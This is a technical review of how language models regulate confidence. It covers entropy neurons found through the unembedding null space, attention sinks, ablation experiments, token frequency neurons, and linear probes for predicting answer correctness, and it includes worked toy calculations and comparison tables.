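A neuron whose output lies mostly along directions with tiny σ_j has a small sum, and its logit effects vary little. LogitVar does not depend on a choice of k, but it does not show where in the residual stream the neuron writes. ρ identifies the subspace, but it treats every direction as either inside or outside, even if the singular values on either side of the boundary are nearly equal.

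The weight analyses take little compute. Stolfo and colleagues ran them on a laptop with 32 GB of memory, and needed a data-centre processor only to measure what the neurons do when the model processes text.

### Choosing the size of the null space

The search has no natural cutoff, so two groups can define different null spaces for the same model. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, used the search to find neurons that might affect whether a model repeats a false statement from its prompt or answers from memory. Like the earlier study, they looked for a sharp drop in the singular values of GPT-2 Small, but they put the boundary at 40 directions instead of 12.

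The choice of k matters because ρ never decreases as k grows. If w_out pointed in a random direction, about k/d of its squared length would fall in the null space, and ρ would be about √(k/d). The last column of this table gives that baseline for the values the two groups used.

| Model | Study | Stream dimension d | k | k/d | ρ of a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Stolfo and colleagues | 768 | 12 | 1.6% | 0.13 |
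| GPT-2 Small | Tighidet and colleagues | 768 | 40 | 5.2% | 0.23 |
| LLaMA2 7B | Stolfo and colleagues | 4,096 | 40 | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | Tighidet and colleagues | 4,096 | 96 | 2.3% | 0.15 |
| Phi-1.5 | Tighidet and colleagues | 2,048 | 48 | 2.3% | 0.15 |

In GPT-2 Small, a ρ of 0.3 would be more than twice the chance level with k = 12 but only slightly above it with k = 40. Comparing raw values of ρ across models or papers is therefore misleading unless k/d is the same.

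For LLaMA2 7B, the 40 directions are about 1% of the stream, and Stolfo and colleagues also took the bottom 1% in several other models. A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but it yields a "null space" for any matrix, including one whose singular values decline smoothly and never come near zero. One should check the singular values before calling the bottom directions a null space. Repeating the search with several values of k also helps, because a neuron that stands out at only one of them is a weak candidate.

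The cutoff for neurons is also a judgement call. Tighidet and colleagues aimed for the fewest neurons with strong characteristics and chose 12 of the 8,192 last-layer neurons in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. In all five of their models, the selected neurons made up at most about 0.2% of the layer. Stolfo and colleagues selected six in GPT-2 Small. The scores vary continuously and the boundary could lie elsewhere, so neither number is a count of all the entropy neurons in the model.

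### Large norm is not a reliable criterion

The early searches began with large norms, which makes sense for GPT-2, where entropy neurons have larger output vectors than other neurons. In Llama-3-8B, however, Tighidet and colleagues found that the neurons with a low LogitVar and a high ρ had smaller norms than the rest of the layer, so they dropped norm as a criterion and selected on LogitVar and ρ alone. A search that started from the largest norms would have missed these neurons.

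The small norms can be consistent with the arithmetic above, in which only long writes have much effect, because the length of a write is the activation times the norm of w_out, and a large activation can make up for a small norm. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers, one of which is a linear reading of the stream. Doubling the weights behind that reading and halving w_out leaves the neuron's write unchanged, so the norm of w_out does not determine how much the neuron can add to the stream. Tighidet and colleagues report the small norms without explaining them. A component already present along the neurons' directions could also be part of the explanation.

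Dropping the norm criterion lets in neurons that are of no use to the model. Such a neuron could also have a low LogitVar and a high ρ if training had pushed its output to where it does least harm. In GPT-2, the large norm made this explanation unlikely, since weight decay would have shrunk a useless neuron. For a model like Llama-3-8B, checking this requires activations from real text, so that the norm of the neuron's output can be compared with that of the final residual stream state.

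One should also check how much a neuron's writes vary across inputs. A neuron that always adds the same amount to the null space lowers the model's confidence by a similar factor everywhere, much like the constant bias Katz and Belinkov had in mind. A neuron can adjust confidence from one token to the next only if its activation changes with the input, and the output weights don't show whether it does.

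### Attention sinks use the same part of the stream

Other components besides entropy neurons also write to directions the unembedding matrix ignores. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied the bottom 5% of singular directions in the pretrained 7B, 13B and 70B LLaMA2 models, a subspace it called "dark". The models turned out to use this subspace mainly for attention sinks, though the initial idea was that a model might store long-range information there, where it would not interfere with predicting the next token.

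An attention head distributes a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, so it has to attend to something even when nothing is relevant. Many heads then put most of their attention on the first token, which is known as an attention sink. This keeps an idle head from affecting the output much only if the vector it copies from that token has little effect. In one GPT-2 Medium model, Gurnee and colleagues found that, for the median head, the vector copied from the first token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

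In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, the MLP in layer 3 creates the sink by writing a very long vector at the first token, almost all of it in the dark subspace. The vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers, which erase it. To test what the dark directions are for, Cancedda removed parts of the residual stream after a given layer and measured how well the model still predicted 405 English web texts. After the early layers, removing even the darkest 5% clearly worsened the predictions. Text generated without it often repeated itself, for example by giving the same year over and over.

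Two further experiments traced the damage to the first token. Filtering only that token's residual stream was enough to make the predictions depend on the darkest 5%. Swapping the filtered components between different texts, position by position, removed this special dependence. Every text begins with the same marker, so the swap changed every token except the first. Cancedda concluded that the main function of the dark subspace is to make attention sinks possible.

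That conclusion is compatible with the null space also being used to regulate confidence. The null-space component affects entropy through its length, and a component taken from another text may well have a similar length. Filtering after an early or middle layer also doesn't remove what last-layer neurons write afterwards. The subspaces also differ in size. Five per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's stream is about 205 directions, roughly five times the 40 that Stolfo and colleagues used for the same model.

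Because of this overlap, a large projection onto the bottom singular directions does not by itself indicate uncertainty. At the first token, it mostly reflects the sink. Cancedda also found that some later tokens that attract a lot of attention have unusually large dark components from about layer 13 onwards. These components point in different directions from the first token's, and it remained unclear whether the later tokens are also sinks. A measure of confidence based on this part of the stream should therefore exclude the first token and use the projection onto the directions that the entropy neurons write to, rather than the length of the whole dark component.

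## Measuring what entropy neurons do by ablation

The output weights show where a final-layer neuron writes, but not how much it writes on real text or whether its writing improves the model's predictions. Researchers measure both with ablation experiments, in which they run the model on ordinary text, replace the neuron's activation with a fixed value, and compare the predictions before and after.

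### Separating the two routes to the output

Zero is the obvious replacement value, but it can mislead. If a neuron's activation is usually around 5, the rest of the model has trained alongside a contribution of about 5 · w_out, and removing all of it creates a state that the model never meets. Mean ablation instead uses the neuron's average activation over a dataset, n̄_i. The ablated final state is

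h_abl = h + (n̄_i − n_i) w_out

If a neuron adds the same amount at every token, n_i always equals n̄_i, so mean ablation changes nothing. The method therefore also tests Katz and Belinkov's guess that the neurons act as a constant bias.

Stolfo and colleagues measured the effect on the loss, which for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The total effect is the average absolute change in loss, with the final normalisation recomputed for the ablated state:

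TE = average of |loss(h) − loss(h_abl)|

A second ablation of the same neuron holds the normalisation's divisor at its value from the original run, so the neuron can change the logits only through the product of its output with the unembedding matrix. The average absolute change in loss under this second ablation is the direct effect, DE. The ratio 1 − DE/TE is close to 1 for a neuron that works almost entirely through normalisation and close to 0 for one that works by changing particular logits directly.

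The following numbers are invented. In the toy model with two-entry states, the unembedding matrix multiplies the second entry by zero, and the state (10, 17.3) gives the logits (2, 1, 0) for tokens A, B and C. Suppose a neuron with output vector (0.2, 6) has activation 3 at this token and an average activation of 1. Ablating the neuron replaces its activation with the average, which adds −2 × (0.2, 6) to the state and changes it to (9.6, 5.3).

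| | Length used for scaling | Logits | Loss if A comes next | Loss if B comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.0 | (2.00, 1.00, 0) | 0.408 | 1.408 |
| Ablated, scale recomputed | 11.0 | (3.50, 1.75, 0) | 0.185 | 1.936 |
| Ablated, scale frozen | 20.0 | (1.92, 0.96, 0) | 0.425 | 1.385 |

With the scale recomputed, the loss changes by 0.22 if A comes next and by 0.53 if B does. If the dataset contains one case of each, TE is the average of the two changes, 0.38. With the scale frozen, the changes are 0.017 and 0.023, so DE is 0.02 and 1 − DE/TE is about 0.95.

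The absolute values in the formula matter because ablating this neuron lowers the loss when A comes next and raises it when B does. If A came next 70% of the time and B 30%, a signed average would be almost zero, as if the neuron did nothing, while TE would still be 0.31. But TE does not show whether the neuron helps or harms the model. Also, 1 − DE/TE is not strictly a share, because the two routes can oppose each other. DE can then exceed TE, which makes 1 − DE/TE negative.

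Stolfo and colleagues preferred this ratio to the raw size of the effect through normalisation. A neuron with large weights lengthens the residual stream, so it could have a large effect through normalisation even if it works mainly by boosting one specific token.

An experiment in GPT-2 Small compared six selected entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from the same layer on 25,600 tokens of web text. The total and direct effects of ablation differed substantially for the entropy neurons but not significantly for the random ones. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Across the last layer, the neurons with the largest ρ, the share of the output vector in the effective null space, also had the largest normalisation-mediated effects, so a score computed from the weights alone predicted how the neurons behaved on text. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating entropy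 neurons changed the entropy but rarely changed the top-ranked token, although normalisation accounts for less of the effect in some other model families.

### Removing normalisation altogether

The frozen-divisor calculation uses a model that still has normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed normalisation from the GPT-2 models. They replaced the divisor in one normalisation layer with a constant, fine-tuned the model until it recovered, and moved on to the next layer. The finished models predicted text almost as well as the originals.

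Baroni and colleagues then mean-ablated the three strongest entropy neurons of GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 text sequences. In the original model, ablating any of the three raised the loss, so the variation in their activations improves predictions on balance. In the model without normalisation, the weight-based search found the same three neurons, but ablating them had no effect. A control model, fine-tuned for the same number of steps, kept its normalisation. Ablation had a smaller effect in the control than in the original model, but still had some, so fine-tuning explains part of the drop and the missing normalisation explains the rest. This is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, at least in GPT-2 Medium.

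Removing normalisation also made the model overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first error figure as 0.0019, but gives its confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think the increase in overconfidence is too large to come entirely from the disabled entropy neurons. Removing normalisation also exposes every attention and MLP layer to inputs of more variable size, which may disrupt their contributions to the model's confidence.

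Their results also show that ordinary components can have sizeable effects through normalisation. For each attention head in the original GPT-2 Small, they compared the head's effect on the correct token's logit with and without freezing the normalisation divisor. With the divisor frozen, the estimates were off by about 49% of the true effect on average. Entropy neurons differ from ordinary components in that they have little effect by any other route.

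### Limiting the cost of confident errors

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small is 11.2378, neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues studied it by clipping, a one-sided form of mean ablation. They lowered the neuron's activation to its mean whenever it was higher and otherwise left it unchanged, which isolates the effect of high activations.

Clipping the neuron slightly reduced the loss on tokens the model had predicted correctly, but increased it on tokens where the model had been confidently wrong. In one web text, for example, the model reads "Mes" and confidently predicts "otherapy", but the text continues differently. The neuron is active at that point and reduces the loss. Clipping the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228, gave the same pattern.

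Raising the temperature can lower the average loss because it can reduce the loss on a confident error by much more than it increases the loss on a correct prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model chooses between two tokens and gives one of them probability 0.99. Its loss is 0.01 if that token comes next and 4.61 if the other one does. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.955 and 0.045. The loss on a correct prediction rises by 0.04, and the loss on an error falls by 1.50. The change lowers the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 2.3% of the time when it is this confident.

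A perfectly calibrated model would be wrong only 1% of the time at this level of confidence, so flattening its distribution would raise its average loss. A hedging neuron is useful only where the rest of the network is overconfident. In principle, training could make it active only in those places, and repeated text was one of them.

### Entropy neurons on repeated text

When a passage repeats earlier text, a model can often predict the next token by copying. Induction heads are attention heads that do this. If the text contained "Mr. Smith" and the current token is "Mr.", an induction head attends to the token that followed "Mr." last time and raises the probability of "Smith". Copying usually works, but the next token may be a different name this time, such as "Jones".

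Stolfo and colleagues built 200-token sequences by repeating 100 tokens of web text. (The number of sequences is 100 in the main text and 500 in the appendix.) On the second copy, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy fell sharply, as expected, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Of all the neurons in the last layer, the entropy neurons changed the most.

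The authors then clipped each neuron during the second copy to its mean activation from the first. Clipping 11.2378 cut the entropy by up to 70%. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 raised it slightly, so not every entropy neuron lowers confidence. The entropy on the second copy was already low, so even a 70% cut was small in absolute terms, and exact duplicates of 100 tokens are unusual in natural text. The authors therefore repeated the test on 1,000 web texts that each contained the same six-token phrase twice, and clipping 11.2378 cut the entropy by up to 20%.

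Another of the six neurons, 11.2870, is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repeat and raises the entropy there. Copying is most likely to go wrong at this point, because a match of one or two tokens is weak evidence that the rest of the passage will repeat.

To test whether induction heads cause the change in the entropy neurons, the authors disabled the three strongest by forcing them to attend only to the first token, where heads copy very little, as with attention sinks. Disabling just one of them, in layer 5, lowered the mean activation of neuron 11.2378 on the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Disabling either of the other two alone made little difference, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level on unrepeated text. Disabling non-induction heads in the same layers had little effect.

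The induction heads could influence the neuron by passing on which token to copy or by signaling that copying is happening. To distinguish these possibilities, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over the second copies. This average keeps what the head writes whenever text repeats, but almost nothing about any specific token. Replacing the strongest head's output this way lowered the activation of neuron 11.2378 only from about 9 to about 8, so most of the neuron's response depends on a general signal that the text is repeating.

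However, adding the same averages during the first copy did not activate the neurons much, so the signal is not sufficient on its own. The induction heads' outputs also contribute little directly to the activation of neuron 11.2378. Their direct contribution to several of the neurons that become more active on repeats is negative, so later components must convert it into a positive one. The MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and one attention head in the last layer are candidates because they have strong direct effects, but the authors did not trace the full path.

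Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, looked for the same connection in retrieval-augmented generation, where software adds retrieved documents to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. In each of three models, ablating the five strongest induction heads lowered the activity of the entropy neurons in the median case, while the median change from ablating five random heads was near zero. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it. Ablating the induction heads lowered the probability of correct answers and raised their entropy. On balance, the heads make the model more confident, and the entropy neurons partly offset this effect.

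According to Kuleshova and colleagues, this makes entropy worse at detecting errors in retrieval settings, because an answer that the model has correctly copied from a document can still have high entropy. To correct for this, they multiply the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. For LLaMA2 7B on a set of web-search questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting unsupported answers from 0.65 to 0.72, though the error ranges overlapped. The inactivity measure alone scored between 0.67 and 0.73 in four settings, so the improvement could come from adding a second useful signal, even if entropy neurons were not the problem.

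### Token frequency neurons

Entropy neurons flatten the output distribution regardless of which tokens it favours. Stolfo and colleagues discovered other neurons that adjust confidence through the overall frequency of tokens. A predictor that knows nothing about the context does best by giving each token a probability equal to its share of all text. This is the token frequency distribution, P_freq. The authors computed it for Pythia 410M, a model whose training data is public, and measured its distance from the model's output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

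D_KL(P_freq ‖ P_model) = Σ p_freq ln(p_freq / p_model)

The divergence is 0 when the model's output distribution is identical to the token frequency distribution. It tended to be smaller when the output's entropy was higher, which means the output tended to be closer to the token frequencies when the model was less certain.

To find neurons that cause such shifts, they defined a frequency direction, v_freq, whose entry for each token is the logarithm of the token's frequency minus the average log frequency over the vocabulary. This direction lies in logit space, not in the residual stream. If tokens A, B and C make up 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% of all text, their log frequencies are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and v_freq is (1, 0, −1). Adding a positive multiple of v_freq to the logits favours common tokens, and subtracting one favours rare tokens.

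The ablation then follows the same logic as for entropy neurons, with the frequency direction in place of the normalisation divisor. If l is the original vector of logits and l_abl the vector after mean ablation, the adjusted logits are

l_adj = l_abl + [(l · v_freq − l_abl · v_freq) / ‖v_freq‖²] v_freq

The added term restores the original component along v_freq, so only the neuron's other effects remain. In an invented example, ablating a neuron changes the logits from (4, 2, 0) to (3, 2.5, 0.5). The dot product with v_freq falls from 4 to 2.5, and ‖v_freq‖² is 2, so the correction is 0.75 v_freq and the adjusted logits are (3.75, 2.5, −0.25). If A comes next, the loss is 0.14 originally, 0.52 after ablation and 0.27 after the correction. TE is then 0.38 and DE is 0.12, so 1 − DE/TE is 0.68, which means about two thirds of the neuron's effect depends on the frequency direction.

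In Pythia 410M, some neurons with a substantial frequency-mediated effect also changed the distance to P_freq about as much as some entropy neurons did. Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small also had such neurons, with ratios of up to about 0.6. In GPT-2 Small, however, the entropy neurons changed the distance to P_freq much more than the token frequency neurons did.

Raising the activation of neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M moves the output towards the frequency distribution and lowers the model's confidence. The neuron's output has a negative projection on v_freq, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This is unexpected, because a neuron that moves the output towards the frequency distribution would be expected to promote common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

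The toy frequencies show how suppressing common tokens can bring the output closer to the token frequencies. Subtracting 2 from each of the logits (4, 2, 0) leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives (2, 0, −2), which is twice v_freq, so the model favours common tokens twice as strongly, on a logarithmic scale, as their frequencies justify. Subtracting v_freq once gives (1, 0, −1), which produces exactly the frequency distribution and raises the entropy from 0.44 to 0.83 nats.

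Halving the logits would have had the same result here, but only because the logits happened to lie along v_freq. Unlike rescaling, a push along v_freq can also move a common token above a rare one, or the reverse.

The effect of 23.417 on confidence depends on the kind of text, and it reversed on duplicated text. The neuron's activation rose during the second copy, and clipping it increased the entropy. Clipping also tended to raise the loss on tokens the model predicted well and lower it on tokens the model predicted badly, the opposite of what happened with 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small. A possible but untested explanation is that the token to copy is often rare, so suppressing common tokens makes the prediction sharper.

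The choice of tokens also affects which neurons an ablation study finds. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) describes the same kind of mean ablation in the last layers of Pythia and GPT-2 models, but ranks neurons by how much they change the loss on rare tokens. An earlier study, *Emergent Specialization* (2025), reports that a small group of neurons with a large influence on rare tokens emerges during training, while most neurons' influence stays close to zero. Rare tokens contribute little to an average over ordinary text, so averaging could hide a neuron that matters mainly for them.

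The frequency direction may not be a convenient way to control a model, either. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) reports that preventing a model from writing along the token frequency direction failed to reduce the influence of the model's prior expectations on its answers.

### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

The repeated-text results suggest that entropy neurons may limit copying. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model answers "Italy" if it copies from the prompt and "France" if it relies on memory, though some answers are neither. They always took the model's most probable token, so sampling did not add noise.

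They mean-ablated the selected entropy neurons and counted how many answers changed category. As a control, they ablated 100 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer. In Phi-1.5, ablating the 12 selected neurons, about 0.15% of the layer, moved 2.5% of the "neither" answers to the prompt's answer, compared with an average of 0.3% for the random sets. When one prompt stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, the ablation changed Phi-1.5's answer from English to Japanese.

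The percentages in the following table are shares of the answers that started in each category. The last column compares the overall rate of category changes with the rates for the 100 random sets.

| Model | Neither → prompt, entropy neurons | Neither → prompt, random sets | Memory → prompt, entropy neurons | Memory → prompt, random sets | Percentile among random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
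| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 99 |
| GPT-2 Small | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 98 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 92.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 91 |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying, and their diagram of the mechanism shows the neurons doing this in favour of memory. The "neither" answers support the claim about copying in four of the five models, but the claim about memory has much weaker support. If the neurons inhibited copying in favour of memory, ablating them should turn many memory answers into copies. In Phi-1.5, only 0.4% of memory answers became copies, and 0.3% of copied answers became memory answers. In Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, ablating the entropy neurons turned fewer memory answers into copies than ablating random neurons did. Mistral-7B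 shows the reverse pattern, in which more memory answers became copies but no "neither" answers did.

Ablation also changed some "neither" answers to the correct answer from memory. This happened to 3.1% of them in Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.1% for random sets of neurons, and to 1.4% in Mistral-7B, compared with 0.4%. So in Llama-3-8B, the neurons seem to suppress definite answers of both kinds.

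Ablation changed the category of only 0.1% to 1% of answers, depending on the model. For Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, seven to nine of the 100 random sets had at least as large an effect, and Tighidet and colleagues list these lower percentiles as a limitation. The percentiles also depend on the replacement value. For Llama-3-8B, replacing each neuron's activation with its median instead of its mean lowered the result from the 99th percentile to the 84th, and using its most common value lowered it to about the 60th. In GPT-2 Small, using the most common value changed 93.8% of answers, compared with 0.3% for the mean.

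Taking the most probable token also makes this a poor test of what entropy neurons are known to do. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm, which has no constant term, so changing the length of the final state multiplies every logit by the same factor and cannot change which one is highest. Any changed answers in that model, including the table's largest shift of 6.2%, must therefore come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits, not from the rescaling that defines these neurons. In LayerNorm models, rescaling can decide a near tie because LayerNorm adds a constant term that does not shrink with the rest.

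An entropy neuron can make a copied token less probable while leaving it the top token. Copying then becomes less frequent when tokens are sampled, but an experiment that always takes the top token cannot detect the change. The evidence from repeated text supports the claim that some entropy neurons reduce confidence in copied tokens. Showing that they make models answer from memory instead of the prompt would require a test with sampled answers and with random neurons whose direct effects match theirs in size.

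## Training a linear probe for uncertainty

A linear probe finds a direction from labelled examples. A researcher records activations, labels each one (for instance, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b predicts the label of activation h. Scaling w to length 1 gives a direction in the residual stream. Unlike the search for entropy neurons, this method works at any layer and for any of the five labels. However, a probe relies on whatever correlates with the label in the training data, including features unrelated to uncertainty.

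### The procedure

Training a linear probe starts with collecting prompts and labels. For a correctness probe, this means running the model on questions with known answers and grading its replies. The questions are then split into training, validation and test sets. All answers to the same question should go in the same set because they share a prompt. Otherwise the probe can score well on the test set by identifying questions that were also in the training set.

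The next choice is which token and layer to read activations from. A probe at the last token of the prompt can predict an error before the model writes anything. A probe at the last token before the answer, or at the marker that ends a model's reasoning, can also use what the model has written. If every example comes from the same kind of token, the probe cannot rely on differences in which word it reads. Researchers can't determine the best layer from theory, so they either try them all or fix one in advance, as Braun and colleagues did by reading two thirds of the way through each model.

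One then fits a probe on the training set for every candidate layer, position and setting, picks the one that does best on the validation set, and measures only that one on the test set. Reporting the best of many test scores would overstate the method's performance. If 250 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.75 and each measurement carries an independent random error of about 0.01, the best will score about 0.78 by luck. The chosen probe should also be tested on a different dataset, because a test set drawn from the same source as the training set shares its quirks.

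### Three ways to fit the direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. If μ₁ is the average activation for correct answers and μ₀ the average for wrong ones, then

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Logistic regression turns the projection into a probability,

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h_i + b))),

and chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖²

where y_i is the label of example i. The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part, with a strength λ that one picks on the validation set, keeps the weights small.

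Ridge regression suits labels that are numbers, such as entropy. It minimises the squared error plus the same penalty, and it has a direct solution:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X is an activation minus the average activation, y holds the labels minus their average, and I is the identity matrix.

The penalty is essential because the residual stream has so many dimensions. With 256 activations of 4,096 entries each, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, so perfect accuracy on the training data is little evidence that the probe detects uncertainty.

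The three methods give different directions when entries of the activation are correlated. Suppose the first entry averages 1 higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and the second has the same average for both. Within each group, both entries have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0), which gives the second entry no weight. With little or no penalty and normally distributed activations, both regressions give the direction (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away. The negative weight on the second entry subtracts noise that it shares with the first, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88.

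The weight of −0.8 reflects a correlation in the noise; it does not mean that the second entry is lower when an answer is correct. That correlation may exist only in the training questions. If it vanished on new questions, the regression direction would score 0.71, while the difference of means would still score 0.76. A strong penalty reduces this risk, since both regression directions approach the difference of means as λ grows. The methods also agree without a penalty if the activations vary equally in every direction within each group.

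### Scoring a probe

Suppose a probe gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer scores higher in five (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Halving every score leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged but ruins the scores as probabilities. The expected calibration error detects this. It sorts the answers into bins by score and computes

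ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − average score_b|

where n_b of the N answers fall in bin b. With all five answers in one bin, the average score is 0.56 and the accuracy 0.60, so the error is 0.04. After halving, the average score is 0.28 and the error 0.32. The reverse can also happen. A probe that gives every answer a score of 0.6 has no calibration error here and an AUROC of 0.5, so it is useless for telling good answers from bad.

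Some studies instead report the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), for which lower is better. AURC is the average of the error rates for the highest-scoring answer alone, the top two answers, the top three, and so on through the full set. In the example these rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.20. Like AUROC, AURC depends only on the order of the scores.

### Early probes for semantic entropy and for missing knowledge

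Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) showed in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that a probe on hidden states can approximate semantic entropy. To make the labels, a researcher still has to sample perhaps ten answers to each training question and group them by meaning. Once the probe is trained, an estimate for a new question takes one dot product. Because the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, even a perfect probe would miss errors that the model repeats in every sample.

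Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, trained probes to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, using a larger model as the reference. If a small model's next-token prediction is uncertain and a much larger model's is not, the small model's uncertainty was probably reducible. If both predictions are uncertain, several continuations may be reasonable. The comparison helps because the small model's weights alone do not show how much of its entropy comes from lack of knowledge. The reference is imperfect, since a fact that neither model has learned looks like a question with several right answers, and the larger model can be confidently wrong.

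### Probes on a forecasting model

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger search in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B further trained to predict news events. A typical prompt contains a question, such as where a court hearing will take place, and several retrieved articles. The model reasons, answers and states a probability that its answer is correct.

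The researchers generated one answer per training question and had another language model grade it. They then trained probes at all 36 layers, at seven points from the start of the reasoning to its end, and tested them on ten answers to each of 302 new questions. Each probe combined the activations of all N tokens up to its reading point, in one of three ways:

- Mean pooling takes the plain average. The probe on top of it still amounts to a single direction, since its score is the average projection of the tokens plus a constant.
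- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights softmax(Xq), where the rows of X are the token activations and q is a second learned direction that determines which tokens count.
- Covariance pooling computes (XL)ᵀ(XR)/N, where the learned matrices L and R each reduce an activation to 64 numbers. The result records how pairs of these numbers vary together across the text, which no single direction can express.

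The probes ranked answers best in layers 19 to 24. Probes that read only the prompt already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten answers to a question share the same prompt activations, so these probes can only be predicting which questions the model tends to get right. The covariance probe that Sarfati and colleagues chose, which reads layer 21 late in the reasoning, also scored about 0.76.

The pooling method affected calibration more than ranking. Attention and covariance probes both ranked the answers well, and about equally so, but attention probes were persistently overconfident while covariance probes were far better calibrated. The chosen probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probability. When the stated probability was about 0.93, the model's answers were right 70% of the time.

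The stated probability also had an AUROC of about 0.76, so on these questions the probe improved only the calibration. Correcting the stated probabilities, for example by replacing 0.93 with 0.70, might give much of the same benefit, but the forecasting comparison did not include such a correction. Selection may also have helped the probe slightly, because the paper tests every combination of layer and reading point on the test questions and justifies the choice of covariance pooling by its best result.

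The probe could be partly detecting whether the prompt contains a good candidate answer. The model was right on 86 to 94% of questions whose articles mentioned the answer, and on only 26 to 33% of the others. If one prompt in ten mentions the answer, and accuracy is 90% with it and 30% without it, a probe that detected only this mention would have an AUROC of 0.62. That would account for about half of the gap between chance and 0.76. A good candidate in the prompt is a legitimate reason to be confident in a forecast, but a direction that tracks its presence may have little value on questions without articles. On a set of sports questions with almost no retrieved text, the probe's calibration error was 0.064, compared with 0.089 for the stated probability, so at least its calibration did not depend entirely on the articles.

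### Directions from words instead of labels

Braun and colleagues built the four directions of U-Space without grading any answers. They started from two published lists, one of 61 words that signal doubt, such as "dubious" and "unclear", and one of 348 words that people associate with certainty, such as "doubtless". They used a small language model to sort both lists into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They dropped words that a model splits into several tokens.

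A word's row in the unembedding matrix shows how to raise its logit at the final layer. To get a matching direction at an earlier layer, one has to account for everything the later layers do in between. Braun and colleagues approximate this with a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Its entry in row i and column j tells how much entry i of the final state changes when entry j of the earlier state changes slightly. The average runs over generic text, and it includes the effects on later tokens as well as on the current one. For Magistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral, 100 passages from Wikipedia were enough to estimate it. The direction for word a is then

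g_a = Jᵀ diag(γ) W_Uᵀ e_a

where e_a picks out the word's row and γ is the learned scaling of the final normalisation. The projection g_a · h estimates how strongly the state h pushes the model towards writing the word, now or later.

Within each category, they scale the word directions to length 1, then subtract the average direction of the certain words from that of the doubtful words. This removes what both groups share, such as a formal register. If B holds the four resulting directions as columns, U = B(BᵀB)^(−1/2) makes them perpendicular while changing them as little as possible.

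The score uses the state at the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Projecting this state onto the four directions gives four numbers, α. The score is the length of the vector obtained by rescaling α to length 2 and applying softplus, ln(1 + exp(x)), to each entry. If α points equally towards doubt in every category, the rescaled entries are all 1 and the score is 2.63. If it points equally towards certainty, they are all −1 and the score is 0.63. The softplus keeps a strong sign of certainty in one category from cancelling a strong sign of doubt in another. However, the rescaling gives a state that barely extends into U-Space the same score as one that extends far into it in the same proportions.

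Finally, Braun and colleagues multiply this score by the average next-token entropy over the reasoning. They tested the result on four question sets, comparing only answers of similar length. The AUROC values, averaged over the four sets, were:

| Model | Answer length | Average entropy | U-Space score alone | U-Space × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.521 | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
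| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.527 | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.710 |
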